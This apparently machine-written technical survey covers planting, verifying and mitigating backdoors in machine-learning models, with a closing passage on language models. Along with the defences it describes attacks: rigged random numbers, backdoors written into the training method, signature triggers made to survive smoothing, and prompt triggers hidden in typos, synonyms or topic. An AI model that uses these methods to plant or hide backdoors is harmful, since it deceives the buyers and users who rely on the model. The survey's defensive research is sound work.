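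Other methods rely partly on trust instead of mathematics. A secure processor can certify what it ran with little overhead, but the buyer has to trust its manufacturer and the program inside. Alternatively, several suppliers can run the same training. If their results differ, a referee can search their records for the first disagreement and repeat only that step. By halving the range each time, the referee can search 80,957 steps in at most 17 comparisons. This works if at least one supplier is honest and all the suppliers' hardware gives identical results for the same computation.

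### Why the random numbers need a certificate too

A supplier who plants a backdoor by drawing random numbers from a "Gaussian pancakes" distribution does the rest of the training honestly, so a replay or proof of the training has to cover the source of those numbers as well as the calculations that use them.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers itself, as another input to the training. The supplier can prove that it generated them correctly. Or a group of servers can produce them together through a coin-flipping protocol, a method Manuel Blum introduced in 1981.

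In the simplest version of such a protocol, each server picks a secret bit, and the joint result is 1 if an odd number of servers picked 1. If three servers pick 1, 0 and 1, the result is 0. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because its bit is equally likely to leave the result unchanged or reverse it, whatever the others picked.

The servers have to commit to their bits before revealing them, or the last one could choose its bit to control the result. Each server can commit by publishing a hash of its bit combined with a long random string. Without the string, anyone could hash 0 and 1 and see which matched. The protocol also needs a rule for a server that sees the others' bits and withholds its own to block an unfavorable result.

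Using a standard generator with a published seed, as Gensyn did, already restricts the trainer. A 64-bit seed allows about 2 × 10^19 possible tables of random numbers. In the network that Collins and colleagues tested, the chance that an honest table would fit a given key to within 0.001 is about 10^(−3,239). If the generator's output behaves like true random numbers, trying every seed wouldn't produce a table that fits any key the trainer could describe that closely.

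Choosing the seed still gives the trainer some influence. With enough compute, a trainer can try a million seeds and keep the one whose model happens to have a one-in-a-million flaw. Taking the seed from the client or from joint coin flips prevents this if the trainer fixes the data and method first. The random number generator also has to be trustworthy, as Dual EC DRBG showed.

### A trainer who also chooses the data and the method

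Goldwasser and colleagues point out that all three remedies help only a client that knows exactly what computation it wants but lacks the computing power to run it. Many clients also hire a supplier for its expertise and let it choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure. The researchers consider this case much harder and leave it to future work.

A proof of training shows that the weights follow from a particular method and dataset, but not that the method or the data are harmless. If Snoogle's method ends with an instruction to multiply one layer by a certain matrix, as in the attack by Eggen and colleagues, Snoogle can prove that it followed the instruction. Certified random numbers don't prevent this, because Snoogle has written the backdoor into the method.

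An auditor who can read the method might question such an instruction and could insist on a standard procedure. The data are harder to inspect. A person reading five tokens per second without a break would need about 2,500 years to read Gensyn's 400 billion tokens. Software can search them for known triggers, but models trained on the texts in *Winter Soldier* learned a secret that never appeared in the data.

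Zero-knowledge proofs make inspection even harder, because they let the supplier prove that it used the dataset it committed to without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The supplier proves the training once and later answers auditors' questions about the hidden data and weights, with a proof for each answer, but the auditors still have to know what to ask.

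Verified training nevertheless limits what a malicious supplier can do. With a standard method and certified random numbers, the supplier can't write a hash lock into the weights, plant Gaussian pancakes or obfuscate the result. The supplier can still poison the training data. If the secret rule affects only the labels, Kaneko's result implies that a defender with enough labelled triggers can learn the rule. If the supplier also designs the training texts around the secret, no comparable guarantee exists.

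The table lists the checks in this section. The model sizes are the largest in the sources described above.

| Assumption | What it proves | What survives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file should equal the base | Every weight is the same | Any backdoor in the base | About a minute to hash 14 gigabytes |
| The file is a stated transformation of the base | The supplier's file matches the stated result, within any tolerance | A backdoor in the base, including one that rounding activates; changes within the tolerance | One run of the transformation |
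| The model is a fine-tune of the base | Which weights changed, and whether the change has the promised form | A backdoor trained into the permitted weights | Subtracting one file from the other |
| The edit is small | Only that the weights are close to the base's | A weak spike hidden in weak noise; a small change that activates a dormant check | Subtracting one file from the other |
| The supplier has few possible edits | A defender with unlimited computing power can recognise random triggers of very rare backdoors | Triggers that the attacker designs | About 19 billion examples per vote for an adapter with 4 million parameters |
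| Auditors replay every training step | The weights follow from the published data, method and seed | Poisoned data or a harmful method | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the replay; 1.61 billion parameters |
| Auditors replay a sample of steps | The checked steps match the record | A false step that nobody checked; poisoned data | Fine-tuning 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus the replay; up to 14 billion parameters |
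| The supplier proves every fine-tuning step in zero knowledge | The adapter follows from the committed base and data | Poisoned data, which may stay secret; rigged random numbers, unless the proof covers them | About 1,000 times the work of each step; 13 billion parameters |
| The supplier proves the finished model's score | The committed model achieves that score on the auditor's texts | Any backdoor that those texts don't trigger | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens; 13 billion parameters |
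| Verified training also uses certified random numbers | The trainer didn't rig the random numbers | A backdoor in the data or the method | A seed from the client, an additional proof or a coin-flipping protocol |

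## Making backdoors harmless without finding them

Verified training doesn't protect a buyer against poisoned data or a harmful training method, and most suppliers offer no proof of training. A buyer can still protect itself while using the model by working out each answer from the model's outputs on several other inputs. This can succeed even if no efficient auditor can tell whether the model has a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't control the true answers that the model should predict. If those answers follow a regular pattern, the model's outputs on ordinary inputs can reveal the right answer for an input that contains the backdoor's trigger.

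### Averaging over nearby inputs

The simplest method, called smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it in 2022 for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. If h is the suspect model, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t is a vector of n independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ, the smoothing radius. For any two inputs x and x′,

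|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

This holds for every model, even a maliciously trained one, because noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution. With σ = 16, a trigger of length 1 changes the smoothed output by at most 3.84/16 = 0.24. If a bank approves a loan only when the output exceeds 0.24, it therefore knows that no trigger of that length turned a negative output into an approval. The published proof drops a term, but the bound is correct. The standard formula for the overlap of two bell curves gives a tighter bound, with about 0.8 in place of 3.84.

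Smoothing also blurs differences that should affect the model's output. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it raises the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√n if the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. The √n appears because the noise vector has a length of about σ√n, which is far greater than the trigger's length.

For a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels and σ = 16, the bound is 3,200L. Keeping it below 0.1 requires L to be at most 1/32,000, so pictures with true answers of −1 and +1 must be at least 64,000 apart. This is impossible because no two greyscale pictures of this size are more than 25,500 apart. With the smaller factor, σ = 3.4 is enough and the required distance falls to 13,600. But even this guarantee covers very little, because a trigger of length 1 changes a single pixel by one brightness level.

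The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than the bound, and a buyer can measure it. The limit on the trigger's effect needs no assumption about the true answers, so the buyer can smooth any model and then test its accuracy on labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter suggesting that several ordinary networks stay accurate after smoothing. The method multiplies the computation, since estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries for each input.

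### How an attacker escapes smoothing

An attacker who knows σ can design a larger trigger that survives the noise. Ngo and colleagues hid a text and its signature in the lowest bits of a picture's pixels, where noise would destroy them. An attacker who expects a σ of 16 brightness levels could write the same data in pure black and white pixels, each of which would be misread only if the noise reached about eight standard deviations. A 512-bit signature would fill a square of about 23 by 23 pixels, which a person would notice but an automated system might not.

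The user can respond by increasing σ, but too much noise eventually makes the model useless. With random Fourier features, a random change of length 1 flips the answer about half the time. Noise strong enough to cover a key of length 20 would bring the average output close to zero for every input, with or without the trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a different weakness. Smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near the input, but an attacker who wants to favour one customer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around that customer's application. With 100 coordinates, a region spanning a tenth of each coordinate's range contains only one in 10^100 of the possible inputs, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the change. The smoothed model would give similar answers throughout the middle of this region, as the theorem guarantees, but they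 would all be wrong. An attacker can also do this by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

### Moving the question to random inputs

A safer method is to query the model at individually random inputs, so that an attacker can't prepare for them. Suppose each input consists of three digits, a, b and c, and the right answer is the last digit of 3a + 8b + 4c. For (7, 2, 9), the sum is 73 and the answer is 3.

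A user who doesn't trust the model on the input (7, 2, 9) picks three random digits, say (5, 1, 6), and adds them to the input, keeping only the last digit of each sum, to get (2, 3, 5). The model's answers should be 0 for (2, 3, 5) and 7 for (5, 1, 6). Subtracting gives 0 − 7 = −7, and adding 10 to get a single digit gives 3, the answer to the original question. The user never queried (7, 2, 9), so it doesn't matter what the model outputs there.

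In general, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The two queries are related, but each on its own is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 possible inputs. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, each query has a 1% chance of hitting an error, so the estimate is wrong with probability at most 2%. This is true for every x, including a trigger, provided the attacker can't predict r.

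Repeating the calculation with new random digits and taking the majority answer quickly lowers the risk of failure. That risk is at most 0.12% with three runs and 0.008% with five. With eleven, it is about one in 37 million.

A problem is random self-reducible if the answers to random instances of it are enough to answer any instance. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using this property to correct programs that were wrong on a small share of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply it to backdoors.

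### When the attacker's choice stops mattering

A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the suspect model and may also use labelled examples. Under their definition, it is secure if its output has almost the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker's choice of backdoor hardly affects the result.

The proofs assume nothing about the model except its accuracy, so the guarantee covers signature checks, Gaussian pancakes, obfuscated models and poisoned models. The user can check accuracy on labelled examples, which leaves the pattern in the true labels as the only security assumption.

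Here the attacker chooses the trigger but not the true function, which reverses the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chose the original function and the trigger was drawn at random. The theory therefore covers Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" service, where the trigger is designed rather than random.

A mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, since a user who can train a new model can ignore the suspect one. A local mitigator produces one clean answer at a time, while a global mitigator produces a clean model.

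### Local mitigation for linear and polynomial labels

The method of adding and subtracting works for digits because the sums wrap around, but it can fail for ordinary numbers. If a model handles incomes up to 100,000, adding a random amount to an income of 90,000 will often take it out of range, where the model may be inaccurate even if it is accurate on normal applications. The distribution of x + r also depends on x, which the attacker chose.

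Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x. They choose the distances so that each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the whole permitted region. If the true function is linear, its values at the two points determine its value at x. The mitigator repeats this with many pairs and takes the median of the resulting estimates.

Extending the line back to x magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge, so half of the random points fall between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x to the edge. Suppose the edge is at distance 1 from x and the two points are at 0.986 and 0.997. If the model's outputs there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate at x is off by about 0.18.

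The theorem therefore requires a very accurate model. For inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region with n coordinates, the true labels must lie within δ/(20n) of a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. The suspect model's outputs must be equally close to the labels on at least 99% of inputs. The mitigator's answer is then within δ of the linear function at every input, except with negligible probability. With 100 coordinates and δ = 0.1, the model's outputs must be within 0.00005 of the labels on at least 99% of inputs.

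The proof discards pairs of points that are too close together. It allows up to 32% of the remaining pairs to contain a bad value, compared with 2% in the digits example. That is still less than half, so the median falls among good estimates. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

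An attacker can still decide where in the range of ±δ the answer falls. If a model sets interest rates, this could mean a small discount for every customer who pays. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer two remedies:

- If the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious, the mitigator can compare the model's outputs with some labelled examples, estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. The answers are then right on average, although the attacker can still make them more or less variable. The magnification of errors also falls from about n to n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 with 100 coordinates, if we ignore constants.
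- The user can add a random offset to each answer and round down. With δ = 0.01 and rounding to multiples of 0.1, the attacker's influence changes the rounded answer at most about 10% of the time, but the error can reach 0.11.

When the true labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator picks d + 1 points on a line through x and fits a polynomial to the model's outputs there. The model's errors grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where n is the number of coordinates. For a quadratic function of 100 coordinates, this factor is about 160,000, so an answer within 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 0.0000006, ignoring constants. That is close to the limit of ordinary network arithmetic, and a cubic function would require more precision than such arithmetic provides. A better algorithm may not help much, because Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that similar error growth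 is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

### Global mitigation for Fourier-heavy labels

The global mitigator applies to inputs made of bits, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For example, the majority of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The majority function is ½-heavy.

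The mitigator queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, using an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. It then discards these weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. The model contributes only the list of parities, and a rare backdoor can't alter this list. Each weight is the average of the answer times the parity, so changing one answer in 1,000 moves a weight by at most 0.002, which is far too little to erase a weight of ½ or create one of that size.

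The theorem requires every input to be equally likely. For yes-or-no answers, the true labels may differ from a τ-heavy function on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, and the suspect model may err on at most the same fraction. For the majority function, this limit is about 0.17%. Under these conditions, the new model is statistically almost independent of the attacker's choices.

Global mitigation can take much less computation than learning. Suppose the true answer depends on 10 unknown bits out of 1,024. There are about 3 × 10^23 possible sets of ten, and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples as the number of bits grows. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can query a model that already works. But here τ may be as small as 1/512, so the model can err on at most about one input in 38 million. Confirming this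 accuracy would take roughly 100 million labelled examples, which may be impractical even though the check is efficient in theory.

The table compares the basic theorems. The number s is the security parameter, and the chance of failure is negligible in s.

| Pattern in the true labels | Result | Required accuracy of the suspect model | Labelled examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-heavy function of n bits | A whole clean model | Errs on at most a share (τ/12)² of inputs | Order (s + log(1/τ))/τ², divided by the permitted extra error | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s |
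| Linear function of n numbers | One answer, within δ | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | None | Order s |
| Polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One answer, within δ | Within δ divided by order (nd²)^d, on all but a share 1/(20d) of inputs | None | Order ds |

The examples in the table don't include those for checking the model's accuracy.

Some such pattern is necessary, because if a coin toss decided the right answer for each input, querying the model at one input would reveal nothing about any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator with k examples and q queries could then do no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples. They also apply a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that query access gives no general advantage to a method that has to work for every distribution of inputs.

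Enforcing the pattern can also introduce errors into an honest model. If a bank's true rule is linear except for a legitimate exemption for a few customers, the mitigator overrides the exemption as it would a backdoor.

### Hostile inputs to an honestly trained model

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask when mitigating an attack is easier than detecting it. (They later retitled the paper *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*) Their results concern hostile inputs, not audits of weights, because the trainer in their game is honest and works with the defender:

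1. The trainer learns a model f from labelled examples and shows it to the attacker. It may also pass private information to the defender.
2. The attacker, who has fewer examples, submits a batch of inputs.
3. The defender either raises an alarm or accepts the batch. In the detection version, f supplies the answers. In the mitigation version, the defender supplies its own.

A successful defence rarely raises an alarm on ordinary inputs. If it accepts a hostile batch, nearly all the answers must be right.

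For classification, where each input has one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a task has a detector exactly when it has a mitigator. A detector becomes a mitigator if it passes on f's answers along with its alarm. To act as a detector, a mitigator compares its own answers with f's and raises an alarm if too many differ. If the permitted error rate is 1%, this detector raises an alarm when more than 4% of the answers differ, and its guarantee weakens to an error rate of 7%.

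This doesn't contradict the theorems on undetectable backdoors. A bank that ran a mitigator beside Snoogle's classifier could flag every application on which the two disagreed and might catch a trigger when a customer submitted one, but an auditor who has only the weights has no triggered application to test. Gluch and Goldwasser also warn that their equivalence may fail when the trainer is malicious.

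The comparison fails for generative tasks, where one input has many acceptable outputs. Two good summaries of an article will differ, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every output. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that has a mitigator but no detector.

Each input in this task is a puzzle with a difficulty level. A valid answer to a puzzle at level k is another puzzle at least √k levels higher. Producing harder puzzles requires more digital signatures, which a learner can get only from labelled examples. A model trained on about 10,000 examples can answer puzzles up to roughly level 10,000, and its hardest answers reach about level 10,100.

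An attacker with very few examples can start with an easy puzzle and repeatedly feed the model its own answers. After about 200 rounds, this produces a puzzle that the model can't answer, which the attacker then encrypts. Because half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, no efficient detector can identify this one as unusually hard, even with many more examples than the trainer had.

A mitigator doesn't need to know how hard the puzzle is. It collects on the order of 100 new examples that the attacker hasn't seen, uses them to make a slightly stronger model, and answers with that model. The original model contains no puzzle that the stronger model can't solve, so the attacker can't get one.

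The proof assumes strongly unforgeable signatures and two more advanced tools. The first is fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, in an identity-based version that also lets the attacker check that the model's encrypted answer is wrong. The second is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can verify, which shows that a puzzle's maker has enough signatures without revealing them.

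### Which real tasks have the necessary structure

The digits example is closest to tasks in arithmetic and cryptography, where exact algebraic rules hold for every input. Few commercial models do such work. Prices, risks and medical measurements may be roughly linear over a limited range, but seldom to within 0.00005. Real data are also not spread evenly over a convex region. In loan applications, income and requested amount tend to rise together, so evenly distributed queries would include many combinations that no customer has and that nobody has tested the model on.

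If the true labels are close to linear, the buyer can more simply fit a new linear function and discard the suspect model. With 100 coordinates, this takes perhaps a few hundred labelled examples. Local mitigation saves the most when labels are expensive, as when each one requires a laboratory test. The buyer can check part of the linearity assumption, since Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a method that tests, under certain conditions, whether labels are close to linear.

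No one knows how to describe image classification as a low-degree polynomial or a short list of parities. Smoothing applies to it more naturally, but works only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that self-reducibility could lead to practical defences, and they report no experiments.

Two recent experiments on backdoored image classifiers give only indirect evidence about smoothing and self-reduction, because neither measured how well those defences work. Noisy inputs would probably disable the signature backdoor in the form that Ngo and colleagues tested in 2025. In 2026, Eggen and colleagues tested adding noise to the weights, which is a different defence from averaging over noisy inputs.

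These theorems are even less useful for language models. There is no obvious equivalent of x + r for a prompt, and the answer to one question can rarely be worked out from the answers to two random ones. Gluch and Goldwasser's puzzles show that mitigation can be possible for a generative task even when detection isn't, but their method relies on a task designed for the proof.

A user can still apply the general idea by rewriting every prompt before the model receives it. If the trigger is a pattern of typing errors, as Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, a spelling corrector would erase it even if nobody knew it was there. An attacker who expected this could instead encode the trigger in the choice between synonyms. The user could then paraphrase each prompt, but that might change the meaning of an ordinary question. The attacker could also respond by using the subject of the prompt as the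 trigger, which a good paraphrase has to preserve.
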